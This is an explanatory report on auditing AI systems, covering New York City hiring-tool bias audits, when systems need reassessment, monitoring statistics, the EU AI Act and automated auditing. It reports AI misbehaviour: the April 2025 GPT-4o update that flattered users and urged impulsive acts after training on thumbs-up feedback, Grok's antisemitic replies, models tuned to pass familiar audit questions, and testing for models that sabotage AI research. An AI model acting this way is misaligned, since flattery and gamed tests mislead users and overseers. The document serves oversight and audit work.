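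Current audits of hiring tools also don't examine whether a language model agent, which looks things up before it decides, looks up more information on applicants of one race or sex than on those of another. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of bias tests for such agents, measures this. An agent could shortlist men and women at equal rates, giving it a perfect impact ratio of 1.0, and still put the women through more checks.

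### What the published audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city kept no public collection and employers put audits in very different parts of their websites. The team found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group.

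In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. This share can be high even when low ratios are rare, because a report contains many ratios and one low ratio is enough for the audit to count. The 13 different reports that Wright and colleagues had collected a year earlier contained 386 ratios, about 30 each, and only nine were below 0.8.

All the low ratios in Gerchick and colleagues' collection came from comparing racial groups, or combinations of race and sex, and none came from comparing men with women. Some of these groups are so small that their ratios can easily fall below 0.8 by chance. The researchers treated each breakdown (by sex, by race, or by both) as a separate set of results, and 23% of the sets had a low ratio. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. The other 59%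 followed no clear pattern. Chance could explain a good part of these results, but the 41% may well include real bias, and the ratios alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

The ratio is supposed to compare each group with the most selected group, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that did. Auditors had disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. One, for instance, seems to have considered only groups that made up more than 2% of the data.

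The law's rules also let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. There is a sensible reason for this, since a ratio based on four people means very little. But the groups left out are mostly Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives, so the audits are least informative about groups that already face disadvantage. In the reports Wright and colleagues examined, a fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason.

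Some companies drew much stronger conclusions than these figures support. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't appear to state how many applicants were in each group. One auditor said that tools had "passed", sometimes when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

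### Where the numbers came from

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use, and 16% used "test data", which the rules allow when there are too few real records. The researchers couldn't tell which kind the remaining 9% used.

Some audits used test data that had nothing to do with the tool. In at least one, the applicants' scores came from a random-number function in Python. If every group's scores come from the same random range, about half of each group will score above the median, and the impact ratios will be close to 1 however biased the real tool is. Another set of test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. These audits were rare, but their results would have looked excellent to an applicant who saw only the ratios.

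Auditors can pool historical data from several employers that use the same tool, which can obscure a low impact ratio at one of them. Suppose ten employers each have 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. Nine shortlist half of the men and half of the women. The tenth has set its cut-off differently and shortlists half of the men but a quarter of the women. Its own impact ratio is 0.5, but the pooled ratio is 0.95, and all ten employers could publish the pooled figure.

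Gerchick and colleagues think an employer could in theory rely on an audit containing none of its own data, but Wright and colleagues read the rule as requiring every employer in the pool to contribute some. Either way, readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were on.

Pooling may explain why different employers posted identical results, which Gerchick and colleagues call "silent duplicates". Audits of HireVue's hiring tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed likely to include results from the same analyses. DCI Consulting Group, one of the two most common auditors with 20% of the reports, conducted every audit in which the researchers found duplicates. The researchers couldn't establish the cause in every case, and these findings don't show that DCI broke the rules.

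Audits of scoring tools can also miss bias because they compare how often each group scores above the median, and few employers would choose the median as their cut-off. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit gives an impact ratio of 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 15 men and five women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

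The yearly requirement was hard to check too. The researchers found 25 reports from 2023 and could trace a 2024 successor for only 13. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool, and a report from December 2023 wouldn't have needed a successor until after the search ended. Some new reports replaced old ones at the same web address, so readers could compare them only if they had saved the earlier version. A few of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the year before, so they would have added little new information about the tools.

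### Applicants whose sex or race is unknown

Applicants don't have to state their sex or race, and many don't. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for well over half of them. The law requires auditors to state how many people this affects but lets them leave those people out of the ratios.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Let *x* be the number of applicants whose group is unknown. For any one group, the selection rate is lowest if all of the unknown applicants belonged to it and the tool rejected every one, and highest if they all belonged to it and the tool selected every one:

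selected / (applied + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) / (applied + *x*)

Suppose a tool selected 40 of 100 known women and half of the known men, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. The published impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could be as low as 40/150, or 0.27, if none were selected, and as high as 90/150, or 0.60, if all were. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.5 gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2, so the tool could be seriously biased against women or could favour them.

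Across the audits that gave enough information, 70% of the ratios had a lower bound under 0.8. This figure allows for all the missing applicants coming from one group, which the researchers say is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants were split between groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. In the example, if half the known applicants were women, 25 of the 50 missing applicants would be women and the range would narrow to between 0.64 and 1.04.

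They also doubt that the milder assumption is realistic. Someone who expects discrimination has a reason to leave the box blank, so people who leave it blank may differ from those who don't. The 28% still depends on the tool having rejected every unknown applicant in the group. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools are biased.

An auditor can often do better, because the employer should know which of the 50 applicants the tool selected, even if it doesn't know their sex. If it selected 22 and rejected 28, the women's ratio is lowest when only the 28 rejected applicants are women, and highest when only the 22 selected applicants are. If the men's selection rate stays at 0.5, the ratio is between 0.63 and 1.02. But the men's rate could change if some of the 50 were men. In the low case, the 22 selected applicants would be men, and if there were 100 known men, the men's rate would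 rise to 0.59 and the women's ratio would fall back to 0.53. So publishing the selection rate of the unknown applicants, as the researchers recommend, is useful but doesn't replace finding out their demographics.

### Why a missing audit doesn't prove a violation

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report estimates that more than 98% of them use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap doesn't show how many companies broke it.

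In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers and look for the bias audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

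The researchers call the result "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no visible audit has broken the law. They list seven possible explanations:

- The employer doesn't use such a tool.
- It uses one but has never heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool falls outside the law.
- It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for one.
- It has an audit and has decided not to publish it.
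- It sends the notice to applicants privately.
- It has posted the documents where people are unlikely to find them.

Only some of these are violations. The researchers wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Of those, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and one said that, to comply, it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. This may be the law's clearest effect on anyone's behaviour, though nobody knows whether the people who took over the screening were fairer.

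The fifth explanation is the most worrying, because it would mean that the published audits understate the bias in the tools in use. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors also said many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, which is hard to reconcile with the published audits, where only nine of 386 ratios were low. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

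Withholding a bad audit can be rational, because publishing a low impact ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case. Such a case can cost much more than the fines for a single violation, which total $547,500 at the top rate every day for a year. The federal part of this risk may have shrunk since the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion against disparate-impact guidelines, but applicants can still sue.

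The law's supporters expected job seekers to use the audits too. The students clicked through an average of 19 pages each time they searched for an audit, and usually didn't find one. Even an applicant who finds an audit can't compare the tool with human recruiters, because no law makes employers publish impact ratios for their recruiters.

### The Comptroller's audit of the enforcing agency

Researchers don't have the legal powers needed to tell these seven explanations apart. That job belongs to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective".

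The department relied mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's information line. According to DLA Piper, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Because complaints could fail to reach the department, the very small number it received is not evidence that employers were complying. The department had not looked into why there were so few.

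The department had also found one problem in its review of 32 companies that had published audits. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

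This comparison reflects very badly on the reviews, but it can't establish a violation rate for the city. The department took the 32 employers from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had published, so the sample left out employers that had posted nothing. The 17 violations are also only potential, and may remain so because the department would not commit to investigating them fully.

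In its reply, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, check whether companies renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It refused to research the lack of complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. The refusal to look for violations matters more, because applicants who never learn that a tool rejected them have no reason to complain. Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

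Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, the firm behind the duplicated results, which sells audits under this law. DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers on it. Both firms stand to gain if employers expect tougher enforcement. But their accounts agree on the main numbers, and DCI's summary includes criticism of audit quality that could apply to its own industry.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list the automated employment decision tools they use. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described Levine's AI strategy as emphasising enforcing existing laws. That could mean more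 cases under Local Law 144, but hidden fees, personalised prices and subscription cancellation are also priorities. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote in 2025.

The City Council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, in *Local Law 25 of 2026*. None of these changes alters what an audit must measure, so an employer can still comply using pooled data and a median cut-off.

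### Ten proposed repairs

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future audit laws. The table lists each recommendation with the problem it addresses and the main difficulty that would remain.

| Recommendation | Problem | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Public collection of audits, at standard web addresses | Audits take hundreds of hours to find | Employers that think they are exempt won't appear |
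| Keep old audits online | New reports overwrite old ones | The tool may have changed between audits |
| Standard, machine-readable format | 86% of audits had no identifiable date of first use | Tidy files can hold poor data |
| Cover more groups, including by age and disability | The law looks only at sex and race | More blanks and smaller groups |
| Give auditors more access | Auditors struggle to get the data they need | Vendors hold much of it, and this law binds employers |
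| Analyse missing data | Published ratios ignore unknown applicants | Ranges may be too wide to settle anything |
| Explain pooling and use realistic cut-offs | Pooled, median-based results can hide bias | Employers have to record and share their cut-offs |
| Set rules for auditors' verdicts | Auditors invent their own "pass" | Somebody has to agree on a standard |
| Disclose who reviews the results and acts on them | Readers can't see any follow-up | Easy to satisfy on paper |
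| Enforce the law and register audits before use | Employers have little reason to comply | Needs staff and money |

The first three look like the best value because they would cost little, expose duplicated results at once and show which employers had skipped a year. Realistic cut-offs would probably do the most to improve the audits themselves, since a ratio calculated at the wrong cut-off can be badly misleading even with perfect data. In principle the audits should also cover age and disability, but applicants who won't state their race may be even less willing to tell an employer about a disability.

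A public collection could also backfire if it makes bad results easier for lawyers to find while employers can still declare themselves exempt. Wright and colleagues would prevent such exemptions by covering any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. This seems necessary alongside the other ten. It would cover the chatbot whose marks count for 30%, but not the one that writes paragraphs.

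Wright and colleagues also suggest setting a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. If the minimum had been 0.8 for every group, more than half of the audits in Gerchick and colleagues' collection would have failed, some of them because of chance variation in small groups. A workable rule would need to account for group size. Better rules on data would also need to come first, because an audit based on random scores would nearly always pass if the groups were large enough.

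## When does a system need to be assessed again?

Under New York City's law, a bias audit is valid for a year even if the software changes. A chatbot can change many times in that period. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o within about a year of adding it to ChatGPT in May 2024. The models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested for bias were current in September 2026, but several of their developers had released newer ones by early December.

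### What makes a finding go stale

A new model version is the most obvious reason to repeat an audit, since retraining can alter almost any behaviour. Smaller changes can matter as much. In an afternoon, a company can rewrite the system's hidden instructions, loosen a filter or connect a new tool without changing the model. If the medical assistant from the earlier example gains web search, it can start repeating bad advice from pages that no auditor has checked.

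A finding can also go out of date when nobody changes the system. *Drift* is a change in a system's behaviour or results over time, caused either by updates or by changes in who uses it and what they ask. In the earlier example, wrong children's doses alone brought the medical assistant's failure rate up to the limit. If a popular parenting site recommends the assistant and questions about children's doses become three times as common, the failure rate triples and exceeds the limit.

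The standard a system is scored against can also change. Metaxa's group scored chatbots against US state abortion laws, and when a legislature changes one of those laws, an answer that was correct can become wrong.

Some of these changes require more work than others. If the law has changed, the auditor can rescore the stored answers under the new one. If the mix of users has changed and the auditor knows the failure rate for each kind of question, recalculating the average may be enough, provided the new users ask their questions in much the same way. If a filter has changed, the auditor needs to repeat the safeguard tests, both on dangerous requests and on the harmless ones it might block. A new model version puts nearly every finding in doubt.

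### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding and chat, and safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. Its own experts spent time talking to the model, and a small number of ordinary users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions by giving them to different people. The automated tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release checks did not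 include a test for sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to launch based on the users' reactions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that got a thumbs-up from users. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. The A/B test also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, so it was probably the check least able to reveal the fault, because a model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test that measures approval.

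The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Staff changed the system's instructions late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, so it didn't announce it proactively, and it later admitted that its release notes had included too little about the changes. An outside auditor who planned to retest after every announced update might not have known to retest. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates in future, to add tests for sycophancy, and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

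OpenAI also said it had realised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen less of a year earlier. This change in how people used ChatGPT made an old gap in the tests more dangerous.

### Sixteen hours of Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and users of the social network X can summon it by mentioning it in a post. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that on 8 July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, in some cases unprompted.

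xAI traced the fault to an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, which had added a set of old instructions to Grok by mistake. *Groks instructies*, an unofficial copy of the company's statement, includes the instructions themselves. Many were harmless, such as an order not to provide links. xAI ran experiments to find out which lines caused the trouble and blamed three of them. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. In a thread full of hate speech, Grok followed the tone of the thread.

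xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and switched Grok off on X at 3:13 that afternoon, about 16 hours after the update. The underlying language model had not changed, and xAI said that no other service using it was affected. A new audit of the model that day would presumably have found nothing wrong.

xAI described a thorough routine for new models, with tests of the model alone and then of the model connected to Grok. It did not say whether the update of 7 July had gone through any of this. The company added new checks before release afterwards, which suggests that the old ones hadn't covered this kind of change well.

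xAI also said that it would put Grok's new main instructions in its public code repository. Publishing them gives outsiders a way to notice changes, but only if the published text matches what is running. On 7 July a separate piece of code had appended extra lines, and someone reading only the main instructions could have missed them.

### Fixed dates, triggers and continuous checks

The simplest schedule is to audit at fixed intervals, as with New York's yearly audits and the yearly safety audits that Illinois will require of the largest AI developers. But a fault can go undetected until the next audit. If a fault is equally likely to start at any time, and the next audit is sure to find it, the average wait is half the interval between audits, or six months for a yearly audit and about six weeks for a quarterly one.

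If the fault is 1,000 wrong children's doses a day, the yearly schedule lets through about 180,000 of them on average and the quarterly schedule about 45,000. The wait is longer if audits can miss the fault. When each audit has a probability *d* of finding it, the average wait is:

interval × (1/*d* − 1/2)

If a fault arises at a random time between audits and each audit has an even chance of detecting it, detection takes an average of 18 months with yearly audits and four and a half months with quarterly ones. Improving the tests can therefore help as much as running them more often.

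Audits on a fixed schedule can miss short-lived faults. A yearly audit on one random day would have had about a one in 550 chance of coinciding with the 16 hours when Grok was faulty, and a quarterly audit about a one in 18 chance of falling within the five days of the GPT-4o update. Even a daily check would have had only a two-thirds chance of catching the Grok fault.

An alternative is to retest whenever a *trigger* occurs, meaning an event that the company and auditor have agreed on in advance. Triggers might include a new model version, edited instructions, a new tool, a serious complaint or a jump in some type of request. Both of the 2025 faults began with an update, so tests triggered by updates would have come at the right time. OpenAI did test its update at that point, but it lacked a test that would have caught the fault. A trigger limited to new models would have missed the Grok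 update. Triggers also depend on the company telling the auditor about its changes, and they miss slow drift unless someone is measuring it.

Continuous checks can catch changes that nobody planned or announced. The company or its auditor scores a small sample of conversations every day and looks for a rise in failures. This takes steady work and access to the logs, and a small daily sample will usually miss the rarest harms. The checks also can't measure anything the auditor hasn't thought to score. OpenAI was watching its users' reactions closely in April 2025 and still needed about two days after the full rollout to recognise the problem.

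Rao and colleagues list the best monitoring frequency as an open question. For something like the medical assistant, it seems sensible to combine all three approaches. A set of a few hundred test questions could run automatically before every change goes live, daily scoring of real conversations could catch drift, and a full audit each year could check whether the tests and criteria are still right. The yearly audit would be too infrequent to find new faults quickly, but it would be a good way to find what the other checks had missed.

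### Why frequent checks raise false alarms

Checking more often shortens the delay, but it also creates more opportunities for chance to look like a fault, just as comparing many groups does. With twelve independent monthly checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%

Daily checks at the same significance level would almost guarantee a false alarm. Pooling the data helps, but an auditor who adds each month's results to the earlier ones and tests the total every month still has about a 20% chance of a false alarm over twelve months.

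After a few false alarms, staff may start ignoring real ones. The auditor could divide the 5% threshold by twelve, as in the Bonferroni correction, but each monthly check would then need about 75% more conversations to have the same chance of detecting a real problem. The auditor would also have to set the number of checks in advance.

*Sequential tests* allow an auditor to look at the results as often as they like. One version works like a series of bets against the system. Suppose the assistant may get at most 2% of dosing questions wrong, and the auditor wants to know quickly if the rate has risen to 5%. The auditor keeps a score that starts at 1. Each wrong answer multiplies the score by 0.05/0.02, or 2.5. Each right answer multiplies it by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97. If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is:

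0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × (0.95/0.98) = 1

So the score doesn't tend to grow while the assistant stays within its limit. In that case, a theorem called Ville's inequality guarantees that the score has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, even if the auditor checks it after every answer and never stops testing. If the true rate is 5%, the score will reach 20 after a little over 200 questions on average. At 10%, it takes about 55.

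This works well for a fault present from the start, but drift usually begins later. Suppose the assistant gets only 1% of the first 1,000 questions wrong. The score will typically fall below a billionth. If the failure rate then jumps to 5%, the score will take around 1,500 more questions to climb to 20.

The usual remedy, known as CUSUM, is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so that a long period of good performance no longer counts in the assistant's favour. This weakens the guarantee, because the score will eventually reach any threshold by chance, and the auditor can only control how often this happens. With 100 questions a day and a threshold of 36,500, false alarms occur no more than once a year on average. A jump to a 5% failure rate will set off the alarm in about a week. A clinician who takes two minutes per answer would spend just over three hours a day on the scoring.

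A rise to only 3% could go unnoticed for months, because the auditor chose the multipliers to detect 5%. The auditor can run several scores at once, each tuned to a different rise, but then has to raise the thresholds to limit false alarms.

*Risk-control methods* help decide how strict to make a safeguard in the first place. Suppose the medical filter blocks any answer above some danger score, and the company wants harmful answers to get through in at most 1% of cases on average. Clinicians label 999 past answers. One such method, conformal risk control, adds one imaginary failure to the count to allow for the next, unseen answer. The company may use a cut-off that would have let through nine harmful answers, because (9 + 1) / (999 + 1) is exactly 1%, but not one that would have let through ten.

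The calculation assumes that future answers will resemble the 999 labelled ones, and drift violates this assumption. Vadlamani and colleagues, in a paper for the KDD 2026 data-mining conference, propose building audits on methods of both kinds, so that an intervention follows automatically when the estimated risk gets too high. They also cite newer methods, such as WATCH, that combine the two approaches to monitor a system as its data change. The proposal is attractive for a system that changes constantly, but they don't test any of these methods on a working chatbot. A guarantee about false alarms also depends on the quality of the labels. If the clinicians or the automated judge miss a new type of failure, the score will stay misleadingly low.

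### Comparing two versions

When a new version arrives, the auditor should give both versions the same questions, so that any difference in scores can't come from one set being harder. Average scores can still hide new failures. If both versions get 950 of 1,000 questions right, the new one may fail 30 questions that the old one answered correctly and correctly answer 30 that the old one failed. Those 30 new failures are worth examining, particularly if most of them concern children.

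Some of the 30 will be noise, and running the old version twice shows how much disagreement to expect when nothing has changed.

The auditor also needs a record of the configuration used in the earlier audit, including the degree of randomness, and of how the answers were scored. If an automated judge was updated between the two audits, the chatbot can appear to have got worse only because the judge became stricter. Keeping the old answers lets the auditor score both sets with the same judge, which is especially useful once the company has retired the old version of the chatbot.

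Old questions lose value as they become familiar. The developer may have trained the new version on them, or simply kept adjusting it until it passed. Vadlamani and colleagues would count an audit as a success if developers use its results to produce a model that then passes. That is a reasonable aim, but it gives developers a reason to fix only what the audit measured. Adding a fresh set of questions of the same kind helps to detect this. In an invented example:

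| | Original questions | Fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 90% right | 90% right |
| New version | 97% right | 91% right |

The new version scores seven points higher on the original questions but only one point higher on fresh ones, so most of the apparent progress is probably due to familiarity with the test.

### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

A well-known debate in 2023 was about whether a change in a model's answers means that it has lost an ability. The computer scientists Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%, and many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become much worse.

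Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. The March version tended to answer "prime" whatever the number was, and the June version tended to answer "not prime", so a test made up only of primes favoured the March version. When Chen and colleagues later included numbers that weren't prime, the gap was far smaller but still real, with scores of 84% for the March version and 51% for the June version.

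The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran as written also fell, from 52% to 10%. Much of the drop occurred because the June version put formatting marks around its code. The code itself was often fine, but the marks stopped it from running when the researchers submitted the whole answer.

An auditor should choose among these measurements based on the claim under audit. If a business feeds the chatbot's output straight into other software, the formatting marks break its product even though the model can still program. If the claim is about what the model can do, such as help with a cyberattack, the auditor should strip out the formatting, try several wordings and include questions with both possible answers. A lower score under one fixed wording is weak evidence that the model has lost an ability.

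### Retesting after a repair

After deleting the faulty instructions, xAI simulated the posts and threads that had triggered Grok's bad responses. An auditor should start with the same test, then add new variations, because a repair can work on the known examples and fail on slightly different ones. The auditor should also rerun the ordinary tests to see whether the repair has damaged anything else, since a chatbot that refuses every question about politics would pass the Grok retest.

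One good answer on a retest is weak evidence that an intermittent fault has been fixed. If a system gave a bad answer to a question 10% of the time, it would still pass a single retest 90% of the time without any repair. It would have to give 29 good answers in a row to bring the chance of an unrepaired system passing below 5% (0.9^29 ≈ 4.7%).

### Reassessment under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets out when certain systems need a new assessment. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, education and law enforcement, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Before putting such a system on the market, its provider must carry out a *conformity assessment* to show that it meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, data and human oversight.

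A system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current definition: a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

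The Act's explanatory notes set a lower threshold for reassessment. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a change that "may affect" compliance is enough, and a new operating system could be an example. A provider often can't tell whether a change has affected compliance without repeating some of the tests, so if only a proven effect counted, it could avoid a new assessment by not testing for an effect.

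*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) works through the case of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The paper is part of a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in how strictly the EU interprets the rule, but it sets out the uncertainties fairly.

| Change | What may shift | Substantial modification? |
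|---|---|---|
| The retailer also ranks staff for promotion, adds performance and attendance data, and analyses candidates' videos | Purpose, data and functions | Likely, unless the original assessment covered it |
| It uses the system for every job it advertises | The range of people affected | Unclear |
| It retrains the system on the past year's applications | Results for different groups | Unclear |
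| It changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off | Who gets shortlisted, although the code stays the same | Unclear |
| The vendor swaps the underlying general-purpose model | Accuracy | Depends on what the original assessment anticipated |

An auditor would have good reason to repeat the bias tests after any of these changes, whether or not the law required a new assessment. Schnurr cites EU product guidance under which even a full reassessment needn't repeat tests on aspects that a change hasn't affected. That makes sense for a machine with a new motor, but it is harder to know what a change to a language model hasn't affected, as OpenAI discovered with an update it had expected to be subtle.

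Providers can also reduce the number of later changes that count as substantial by planning for them in the original assessment. For systems that continue to learn in use, the wording of Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* likewise exempts changes that the provider determined in advance. A good plan might allow monthly retraining as long as accuracy falls by no more than one point and no group's impact ratio drops below 0.9. A vague plan to "improve the model" would defeat the purpose of the rule, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how closely someone examines these plans at the start. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on which changes count as substantial.

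Assessing each system separately can miss faults that arise when systems interact. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to raise the alarm if a patient gets worse afterwards. The alarm is less sensitive for patients whom the first system rated as low-risk. A planned update makes the risk estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The update probably isn't a substantial modification, but it changes the ratings that the alarm relies on, so the unchanged alarm system may start to miss patients who are getting worse.

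The Act's rules on *post-market monitoring* ought to help here. Providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life to check whether it still complies. Where relevant, they must also look at how it interacts with other AI systems. They need a written monitoring plan. The Commission was supposed to set a binding template for these plans by February 2026, but the amended Act instead calls for Commission guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

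A provider must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights count as serious incidents, so discrimination by a hiring tool could qualify. The provider then has to investigate, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that might obscure the cause. Saving a complete copy of the faulty version before repairing it would help both the authorities and any later auditor.

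### When the EU's rules apply

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026), was signed on 8 July 2026, took effect on 27 July and delayed the high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules will apply to hiring tools and the other listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. One reason for the postponement was that the technical standards were late. By October, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published.

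General-purpose chatbots fit this scheme badly because they usually have no original conformity assessment to compare a modified version with. A company that builds a CV-ranking tool on top of a chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to assess it. Schnurr finds it much less clear what happens when personnel staff use an ordinary chatbot to summarise CVs or compare candidates. The situation is even less clear when a chatbot that can act on its own starts doing such work without anyone having deployed it for that purpose.

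The general-purpose AI models underlying these systems have their own rules, which have applied since 2 August 2025 and are enforced from 2 August 2026. Developers can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The European Parliament notes that following the code, unlike following a harmonised standard, doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance.

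The code's safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models, calls for reassessment both after certain changes and at regular intervals. A developer that signs it must update its report on a model when it has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance after further training, new tools or a serious incident. If the developer is making the change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. It must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months unless, for example, the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

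These reports concern large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. They wouldn't normally need updating if a new version of the model wrote weaker reference letters for women, or if a hiring tool that another company had built on the model changed.

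## What should people decide when AI systems carry out the audit?

Auditors who have to repeat their tests after every update soon run out of people to do the work, so they increasingly give part of it to other AI systems, which can write test scenarios, hold the conversations, score the answers and draft the report. The evidence so far suggests that people should still decide what counts as a failure, and should score answers themselves, without seeing the AI's verdicts, to measure how often it is wrong. Having people approve the AI's verdicts is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

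### Why auditors use AI

A fixed team of people can try very little of what users might type into a chatbot. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* that many organisations that adopt generative AI also lack the expertise, staff and time for rigorous testing. The work can be distressing too, because auditors have to read harmful content and sometimes write it.

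Anthropic adds that tests take a long time to develop and can quickly become obsolete as models improve. Reading conversations by hand is also slow, as the medical assistant example showed.

But full automation has weaknesses too. Park and colleagues cite research in which automated testers missed harms specific to a field, and warn that a model may share the blind spots of the model it tests. Whether an answer is harmful often depends on who asked and what they will do with it, and models still don't judge this reliably.

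### The parts of an automated audit

An automated audit usually involves four jobs. A scenario writer invents situations that might expose a fault, a tester acts them out with the system, an automated judge scores the resulting conversations, and a report writer summarises the scores. One model can do several of these jobs.

Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, is mainly for finding unexpected behaviour. Anthropic has used it on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see its results as neutral.

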